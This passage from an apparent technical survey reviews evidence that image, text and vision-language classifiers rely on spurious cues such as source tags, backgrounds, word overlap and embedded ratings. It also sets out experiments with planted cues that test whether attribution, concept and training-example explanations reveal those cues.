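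Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that the hypothesis alone reveals a good deal about the label in natural language inference datasets. People paid to write contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found a similar result: a simple classifier given only single words and word pairs from the hypothesis reached 54.3% on MNLI, a widely used dataset with three possible labels.

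McCoy and colleagues (2019) also tested whether trained classifiers rely on word overlap. In ordinary natural language inference data, a premise usually implies a hypothesis that repeats its words. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs in which the words overlap but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. For example, a banker being in a tall building doesn't imply that the banker is tall. Classifiers trained on ordinary data relied heavily on the overlap.

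Sap and colleagues (2019), as cited by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, found that toxicity classifiers associate African American Vernacular English with toxic speech. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used explanations on a hate-speech dataset and found two more cues: particular words and punctuation such as exclamation marks. Explanations also showed that a classifier for yes/no questions depended on how the question was phrased.

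Words for social groups are another known cue in this task. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, has annotations for eight demographic identities, so researchers can measure accuracy for each combination of identity and label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports 70.1% accuracy on the worst of these 16 groups after a repair designed to help such groups. This suggests that the problem is hard to remove, but the result does not separate the effect of the identity words from other reasons a group's comments might be hard to classify.

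### Ratings written inside film reviews

Some film reviews on IMDB include a score such as "8/10" in the text. Ross and colleagues (2021) observed that changing the score often changes whether a classifier labels the review as positive. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured this effect with the language model BERT. They trained it on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a score.

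| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 9% |
| Replace it with ten minus the rating | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The classifier usually didn't need the rating, but a false rating outweighed the rest of the review in more than a third of cases. Still, a rating is excellent evidence of a reviewer's opinion, and a person who read warm praise followed by "1/10" might also hesitate. The rating is a spurious cue only if the classifier is meant to judge opinion from the prose or will be used on reviews without ratings. The percentages apply only to reviews that contain a rating, so the share of all IMDB predictions at risk is smaller.

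### What first exposed each cue

| Cue | First exposed by |
|---|---|
| Source tag on horse photographs | Explanation |
| Padding around aeroplane photographs | Explanation |
| Punctuation and particular words in hate-speech data | Explanation |
| Phrasing of yes/no questions | Explanation |
| Patient and hospital variables in hip X-rays | Shifted test |
| Markers and borders in COVID-19 X-rays | Shifted test |
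| Surroundings of camera traps | Shifted test |
| Backgrounds in ImageNet | Shifted test |
| Word overlap in inference | Shifted test |
| Negation words in inference | Study of the data |
| Sharpness and contrast in COVIDx | Study of the data |

Shifted tests first exposed the cue in five of these eleven cases, explanations in four and study of the data in two. These attributions are less certain for the forum headers, dialect, identity words and film ratings. Crediting shifted tests with the ImageNet case is also generous, since earlier papers had already reported that classifiers use backgrounds.

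The count understates one advantage of explanations. In most of the shifted tests, the researchers already suspected the cue and built the test around it, whereas explanations revealed a source tag and blue padding that nobody had been looking for. But all four explanation cases come from only two papers, and both were presenting new explanation methods, which is a good reason to feature successes. Edits also provided much of the confirmation. Without the Ferrari edit, the heatmaps of the horse photographs would have been only a strong hint.

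### How common such cues are, and how many go unnoticed

Case reports like these eleven cannot show how common spurious cues are, because researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing, so the total number of searches is unknown. The hip-fracture model that kept its AUC of 0.99 is an exception, but it was reported only as a comparison.

The number of missed cues is even harder to estimate. The source tags went unnoticed for years in a dataset that many researchers used, and people who were examining heatmaps for faults missed the padding. Ravuru and Srivastava searched automatically for cues in two sentiment datasets, one of them the IMDB reviews, and found none that their classifiers exploited. Yet the rating edits show that a classifier trained on IMDB reviews can depend on the ratings. Such a search may miss cues that occur in only some of the reviews.

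Some evidence suggests that the cues one classifier uses can help predict those another uses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy on each class fell in 89 image models when the usual cues were weak or absent. These per-class drops correlated strongly between pairs of models (0.69 on average). Much of the dependence on these cues therefore seems to come from the classes and their photographs, so a cue found in one classifier is worth checking for in others trained on similar data.

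### Background reliance in image-text models

Most of the classifiers in these cases learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, but many newer systems learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, scores how well a caption fits a picture and classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best. Its training data are far more varied than a set of camera-trap photographs, which might weaken the influence of any one background cue.

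Bersch and colleagues also found that their 35 vision models, which include CLIP, still depend on backgrounds. They pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every model became less accurate as the background became less related, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points in total. A minority of backgrounds, often scenes with human-made surroundings, had the opposite effect. The losses are not comparable with those in *Noise or Signal*, which used nine broad classes instead of about a thousand narrow ones.

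Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. One version of CLIP was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The researchers used heatmaps to sort the errors and attributed only 15.6% to the background. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, was more common.

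That sorting probably understates the role of the background. Suppose a model tells two similar birds apart by the water around one of them. If a photo of that bird lacks the water, the model may respond to the bird itself and choose the wrong species, and the heatmap will centre on the bird. The method would classify this error as confusion between similar classes, even though the model failed because it relied on the water.

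Across 18 CLIP-type models, the share of errors attributed to the background ranged from 14% to 36%, and from 28% to 51% when the object was small. Larger models were more accurate, but the largest did not have the lowest share of background errors. The results in *From What to How* (2025) are somewhat more favourable. It found that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than conventional linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better, but that CLIP was unusually easy to mislead with text in the image, like the source tag on the horse photographs.

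Classifiers can fail on images with unusual backgrounds for reasons other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that CLIP models were always at least 5 percentage points less accurate on photographs of animals in uncommon surroundings than in common ones. For two of the models, the gap stayed at about 10 and 6 points even with a method that masks the background, so those photographs must also be harder for some other reason, such as the animal's pose.

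Chatbots that accept pictures have the same weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether an object was present in photographs with and without a spurious cue, something that usually appears alongside the object. On everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, GPT-4o-mini detected the object 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. For Qwen3.5, a newer model, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. When the object was absent, Qwen3.5 falsely reported it in 6.8% of pictures with the cue and 0.3% of those without it.

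These figures are close to the worst case, because Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 candidate cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. The models are also small, and the strongest current systems may do better. But telling the models which cue to ignore did not reliably help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 image-text models on 124 spurious patterns and reported that even the best models frequently relied on such cues.

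### Surface cues in language models

The smaller language models that developers still train as text classifiers differ in how much they rely on spurious cues. Ravuru and Srivastava identified ten surface cues in natural language inference data, then rewrote examples to remove each cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten cues, while the predictions of RoBERTa, a model of similar size, depended on six. RoBERTa did not use cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both were trained on the same dataset.

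Large language models can classify without any training on the task's own examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight of them in November 2026 by deleting every noun from the sentences, which leaves many pairs impossible for a person to judge. They calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

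R is the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps, so 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to chance. The seven models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. ANLI has fewer cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on the two datasets, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been public for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from text published after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the other items.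 The new set is small, and a single volunteer checked most of the items, but the pattern is too consistent to be an accident.

With the sentences intact, the same eight models correctly answered 93 to 98% of the items without cues. They can therefore draw the inference without a cue, which is an improvement on a classifier that fails once its cue is gone. They still exploit the cue when it is present and other information is missing. The experiment cannot show whether they use the cue or the meaning on an ordinary MNLI pair, where both usually lead to the same answer.

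## Tests of explanations on image classifiers with planted cues

If an explanation of an ordinary classifier shows no spurious cue, either the classifier does not use one or the explanation fails to reveal it. Researchers can rule out the first possibility by planting a cue and confirming that the classifier depends on it.

Without a planted cue, researchers often use deletion tests, in which they delete the parts of an input that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this goes wrong, using a classifier that looks for security flaws in program code. Deleting the top 20% of words according to either of two attribution methods lowered the score by about 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. An input with so much missing is unlike anything the classifier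 saw in training, so its response may have little to do with what it used in the intact input.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues to test all three families of explanation. They trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task they added one cue to the training images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty class in the hand X-rays. The cue was a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

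A network may ignore a cue that its training data contain, so Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's dependence with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts for image x, and j is the cue's class. Suppose a network assigns 160 hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty, and 144 of them switch to pre-puberty when the experimenters paste in the tag. The score is then 144/160, or 0.90.

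Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. These cut-offs give a clean comparison, but they leave out networks that depend moderately on a cue, which may be common in practice and are probably harder to diagnose.

### The three measures

Three comparisons then test an explanation method:

- **Known cue.** Explain a spurious network's prediction for an image that contains the cue, and compare the heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
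- **Cause for concern.** Explain an image without the cue, once with a spurious network and once with a normal one, and compare the two heatmaps. A high score is bad, because a user who saw only such images would get no warning.
- **False alarm.** Explain an image that contains the cue, again with both networks, and compare the heatmaps. A high score is bad, because the sound network looks like the faulty one. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the cue.

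Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel changes the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network.

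| Task and method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
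| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag when the image contains it and the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation marks it best, but it also has the highest false-alarm scores. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods produce more false positives than others.

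The first and last columns show how serious the false alarms are. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better on networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than on those that depended on it (0.71). The other methods separated the two kinds of network by only 0.02 to 0.07. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a dog picture could therefore conclude almost nothing about whether the network used it. On the hand X-rays the gaps were wider, from 0.09 to 0.21.

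*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. With these methods, a score of zero does not in general mean that the model is insensitive to a feature, and two models can have different scores for a feature but behave identically when it changes.

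### Why the similarity scores are only a rough guide

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which gives identical pictures a score of 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high, because two pictures of random noise scored less than 0.00023 when they checked. But Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with noise in a toy task in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, and the noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1 for an ideal heatmap.

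The formula for the index suggests why the two results differ so much:

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is a picture's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₐ_b is the covariance of the two pictures. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. If both pictures are dark and nearly uniform, these constants outweigh the other terms and the index approaches 1 whatever the pattern, so two heatmaps can count as similar just because they are mostly blank. Differences between rows of the same task are safer to interpret than the labels "weak" and "high".

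The cause-for-concern column is the hardest to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity at best, so the spurious and normal networks had visibly different heatmaps even without the tag. Under this measure, that difference should count as a warning, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

Their conclusion is plausible, because a difference helps a user only if something in the heatmap points to the missing tag. A user also has just one network, with no sound network to compare it with. But two sound networks trained from different random starts would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. The paper's tables don't include that comparison, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference comes from the tag.

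### Stripes are visible, blur mostly is not

The results for the stripes resembled those for the tag. For the blur, the known-cue scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods, although these networks depended on the blur just as strictly. On hand X-rays, the score for guided backpropagation dropped from 0.81 for the tag to 0.13 for the blur. The false-alarm scores stayed between 0.33 and 0.73.

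One table in the paper's appendix does not fit this result. It gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, in what appears to be the same comparison with the ideal heatmap. The paper does not explain the difference. The text and the example heatmaps support the lower figures, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The drop also makes sense because a tag is an object in one place, so a heatmap that highlights it almost identifies the cue. A blur, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain, is a property of a large region, so highlighting that region makes the cue less obvious.

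Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue if the user already suspects it. They advise users to generate explanations for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the score of the class associated with it. Their experiment models an unknown cue as one that is missing from every image the user inspects. This is a harsh assumption, because many held-out images will contain the cue, just as about a fifth of the horse photographs contained the unsuspected source tag that heatmaps exposed. Neither the known-cue measure nor the cause-for-concern measure covers a cue that appears in the inspected images but that nobody suspects, and whether such a cue is noticed depends on the user.

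### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested the concept-based method TCAV using two kinds of concepts: six regions of the hand that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the planted cues. They tested statistically whether the concepts' scores differed between spurious and normal networks. The scores differed for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no difference for any cue. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

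Finding no difference in the anatomical concepts is weak evidence that none exists, but there is no obvious reason for a network's use of tags to change the wrist score. ACE extracts concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This might remove the need to name the tag in advance, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

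Training-point ranking worked better for the blur cue. For all three cues, when the test image contained the cue, the training images that most influenced a spurious network included more images with the same cue. The user still has to choose a test image that contains the cue to see this pattern.

A developer who relied on a standard quality check would have been wrongly reassured about the spurious networks. The check measures the share of the top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and a higher share is supposed to mean a better explanation. The share rose in the spurious networks because the images of the cue's class all had the cue in common.

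*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce the guesswork in reading such a ranking. The method ranks training images and also draws a heatmap on each to show which part mattered. To test it, the researchers put a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. As the share grew, the classifiers got worse at recognising dogs without the patch and ships with it. The researchers then applied the method to ships with the patch and measured how much of the heatmap fell inside the patch. The inspected image therefore contained the cue in this test too.

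### A trained judge in place of a similarity score

*Explainer Divergence Scores*, by Cardozo and colleagues, is a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures, which it criticizes as hard to interpret and as using different units for each family of explanation. Cardozo and colleagues instead use a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network.

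The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, 100 spurious and 100 normal networks were trained. A judge learned to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and was tested on the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the judge's accuracy on this test, and 50% means that it found no usable information in the explanations.

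| Images and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Flat shapes, training examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes, concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, heatmap | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes, training examples | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3D shapes, concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every score is above chance. With the 3D shapes, the judge identified the spurious networks from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person do the same. They conclude that explanations contain substantial information about unknown cues, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

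The cue was unknown only in the sense that the judge never received a description of it. The judge still learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue. A developer with one network and a real dataset has no such training set, and would need to know the cue already to build one, unless a judge trained on some cues can recognise others. The experiment did not test this. It also used toy shapes, so it does not show whether the faint differences would appear in photographs.

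The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues ask whether heatmaps look different in a way that would alert someone, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether they differ at all. The reply does show that a poor similarity score doesn't prove an explanation contains no information.

### Forcing the classifier to use the cue

A high spurious score shows that adding the tag is enough to change a prediction, but the network may also use other features. For example, it might classify young hands from both the bones and the tag. A faithful heatmap would then mark both and score lower, because the ideal heatmap marks only the tag.

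Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in a 2020 test with birds and dogs, where a network could succeed using either the animal or the background alone. To remove the original signal, they took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced each label with the result of a coin toss, and added an artifact to the photographs with one of the two new labels. The bird then carries no information about the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using the artifact.

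They measured the share of the total attribution that falls inside the altered region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A faithful heatmap should give a value close to 100%, while a random one would give the percentage of the picture that the region covers. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artifact: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. The results come from the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total.

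None of the five attribution methods, including LIME, consistently came close to 100%. SHAP, which assigns credit by a rule from game theory, did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. The methods often marked a watermark when it was present but failed to show that its absence had led to the opposite answer. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, although users most need help with cues they would not notice themselves.

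In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so the bird again partly predicted the label. Under the game-theoretic rule, the artifact should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit when the network is nearly perfect, or at least 80% if r is 0.7. Many heatmaps fell outside the permitted range. Even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate this rule, followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

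He and colleagues obtained better results for some methods with a different test. They gradually trained a network to rely on a planted pattern and checked whether the heatmap covered more of the pattern as that reliance grew. In one example, the correlation between coverage and reliance was 0.979 for a gradient heatmap and 0.607 for LIME. But coverage can track reliance perfectly even when most of the heatmap's highlights lie outside the pattern. Such a method would be useful for comparing two versions of a classifier but would still mislead someone who looks at a single heatmap.

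Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen explanation method before using it on a real classifier, by training a classifier that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. This test takes little effort and would have shown a developer not to use gradient heatmaps to look for blur.

### What a test without people can settle

An explanation that doesn't show a cue can't help anyone notice it, so failure in these tests is fairly strong evidence that an explanation will also fail users. Success is weaker evidence that it will help them, because a viewer can see a heatmap that scores 0.81 against the ideal and still think the tag is a harmless detail, and a judge trained on 140 networks can use patterns that no viewer would see. For this reason, the same paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes a study with 200 people.

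These tests also measure performance with cues that experimenters chose. A planted cue usually appears in every training image of its class, whereas a real one may appear in a fifth of them. Planted cues cannot show how many real cues a method would find, because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. The tests work well for ranking methods under controlled conditions and for ruling some out for a given kind of cue.

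### Methods that describe cues in words

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for cues and describe them in words, so the user does not have to interpret a heatmap or name a concept.

One approach is to generate pictures that a classifier responds to strongly. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the words of an image generator's prompt until the pictures activate the chosen class. A language model then uses captions of the pictures to write a report on what they have in common. The method requires access to the classifier's internal numbers but no training data, and takes about ten minutes per class. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires only the output probabilities. A language model rewrites the prompt after each attempt, according to whether the probability rose or fell. Each attempt takes about 15 seconds, so a class that uses the maximum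 of 1,000 attempts takes about four hours.

In the test closest to a planted cue, DEXTER trained two classifiers to tell faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties. One learned from balanced data, and the other from data in which men were overrepresented in one age group and women in the other. People who knew about the imbalance rated the resulting reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. The reports also closely resembled reports written from the training pictures. Neither result shows that the reports are faithful. Informed raters can reward a report for matching their expectations, and a classifier does not necessarily use every pattern in its training data.

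Running the classifier on pictures made from DEXTER's prompts gives better evidence. On 30 ImageNet classes, these pictures activated the intended class 75% of the time, compared with 65% for pictures made from the class name alone. Almost all of the gain came from the 15 classes known to involve spurious cues, where the rate rose from 43% to 63%. The words DEXTER added therefore described something the classifier responded to.

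Researchers also tested both methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the species, and CelebA, in which few of the blond people are men. UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Researchers used each method's words to sort training images into groups, then retrained a classifier on those groups. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 90.5% with DEXTER's words and 88.6% with UNBOX's, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. The words were good enough for sorting, but these biases are well known, and the researchers knew what a correct answer would look like.

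Another UNBOX test measured how closely descriptions matched the class names. UNBOX scored 0.64 on one network and 0.49 on another, compared with 0.47 and 0.34 for DEXTER. This is a poor test for spurious cues, because a method that answered only "wolf" for the wolf class would get a perfect score without mentioning the snow.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that runs experiments to find which visual cues a classifier relies on. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and checks its conclusion on new pictures with and without the cue. If the classifier's scores do not fit the conclusion, the agent starts again. The paper tests the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in dependence, such as a bird detector that responds fully only when the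 bird is on a beach. Each model combines an existing object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when the cue is missing, rather than learning the dependence from biased data. This makes the right answer certain, but it also makes the dependence unusually clear-cut.

The agent's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check themselves. The agent was less successful with models that had two cues. It found both cues in four of the five models that needed both, but in only one of the five for which either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. These samples are small, but the weakness matters because a real classifier may accept either the animal or the snow as evidence of a wolf.

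The agent also did worse with dependences that go against stereotype, such as an apron detector that prefers men. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's prior associations limit which cues the agent considers. This is a serious drawback in a search for unexpected cues, although the agent did report some new ones in existing systems. It found, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

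Other methods search real photographs, and the cues they can find depend on how they list the candidates. Hosseini and colleagues use an object detector to identify which candidate cues each picture contains, so they cannot find a blur or a change of hue. *SPELUNKA* (2026) extracts every object, descriptor and setting mentioned in written captions. This covers more, but it misses anything a caption writer would not think worth mentioning. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches the network for concepts that a class depends on but that should rarely occur with it in unbiased data. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds in a network trained on ImageNet. The method needs no human labelling, but someone still has to supply data that count as unbiased.

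A classifier may also use different cues in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that methods that find groups of misclassified images do not show whether one cue, several cues or a lack of real evidence caused the errors. It therefore tries to separate the groups and locate each cue in the image.

Methods that list a network's features automatically still need a way to identify which ones are spurious. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to do this for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain. The language model receives X-rays marked where one feature responds most strongly, and rates that feature from 0 (real evidence of disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). Its instructions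 explain the problem with the drains and list drains, tubes, wires and image borders as examples of spurious cues. The test can therefore show that a language model recognises a drain when told to look for one, but not that it would identify drains as spurious without being told.

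## Tests of explanations on text classifiers with known cues

Attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. In a film review sentence shown in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while two others, including LIME, gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did. To find out which methods are reliable, Bastings and colleagues planted cues in texts.

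### Planting words that fix the label

The protocol has five steps:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the original dataset, such as "#0" and "#1", and choose a rule by which they fix the label.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and give each copy the label that the rule requires, regardless of its content. The copies equal 20% of the original dataset, so they make up a sixth of the enlarged one.
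3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue and whose labels follow the rule.
5. Explain the first classifier's predictions on these texts, and check whether the planted tokens rank at the top.

In step 4, only a classifier that uses the cue can beat chance, as with the randomly relabelled birds of Zhou and colleagues. The classifiers trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, and those trained without it scored 50%. Training with the cue lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

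Bastings and colleagues used three rules:

- **Single token.** The presence of "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context.** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third planted token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The last two rules imitate cues such as "3 out of 10", where the number means little without the words around it. The experimenters also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a lone token would not be informative.

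### Precision and rank

Two measures compare an explanation with the planted cue. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored words that belong to the cue, averaged over all the test texts:

p@k = (1/|D|) Σ |topₖ(x) ∩ cue(x)| / k

Here D is the set of test texts, k is the number of tokens in the cue (one or two), topₖ(x) is the set of k highest-scored words in text x, and cue(x) is the set of planted tokens. Mean rank is the average position a reader must reach in the ranking to find every planted token.

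Suppose a text has four words, "#0 dull #1 film", and the ordered pair gives it label 0. Three methods might rank the words as follows:

| Ranking, highest score first | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| #0, #1, dull, film | 1.0 | 2 |
| #0, dull, #1, film | 0.5 | 3 |
| #0, dull, film, #1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last two methods have the same precision, because both put one cue token in the top two. Precision does not depend on where they rank the other cue token. This hardly matters in a four-word text, but in a long review that token could rank third or two-hundredth.

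### No method worked best on both classifiers

The experimenters applied the rules to three datasets: SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (much longer reviews), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. Both represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so the gradient also has several hundred values per word. A developer has to condense these into one score per word, either by taking the square root of the sum of their squares or by averaging them. A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient value by the matching number in the word's list and adds up the results.

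Each entry in the table gives the lowest and highest precision over the three datasets. A random ranking scores 0.10 at most.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (average) | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
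| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (length) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient (average) | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

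The length of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the label. On the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a two-token cue. Gradient times input worked well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. A method that scored perfectly on the single-token cue could still do poorly on harder cues. On IMDB reviews with the LSTM, gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue became a token in context.

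LIME was the most dependable method across the two classifiers, but its precision does not show how low it ranked some of the cue tokens. For the token in context in IMDB reviews, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97. A precision of 0.77 means that both tokens ranked highest in at least 54% of the reviews, so in the others the second token must have ranked about 200th or lower on average, which is near the bottom for reviews of this length. A likely reason is that LIME's linear model gives each word a fixed weight, which cannot express that a token matters only when another is present.

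### How much the settings matter

Even the right method can give a poor explanation with the wrong settings. On BERT, averaging the gradient instead of taking its length cut precision on the single token from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative values cancel. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral text, and the choice of that text also affects precision. For the single token in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with a text of mask placeholders, 0.59 with zeros, and 0.28 with the filler that pads short texts. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 had almost no effect.

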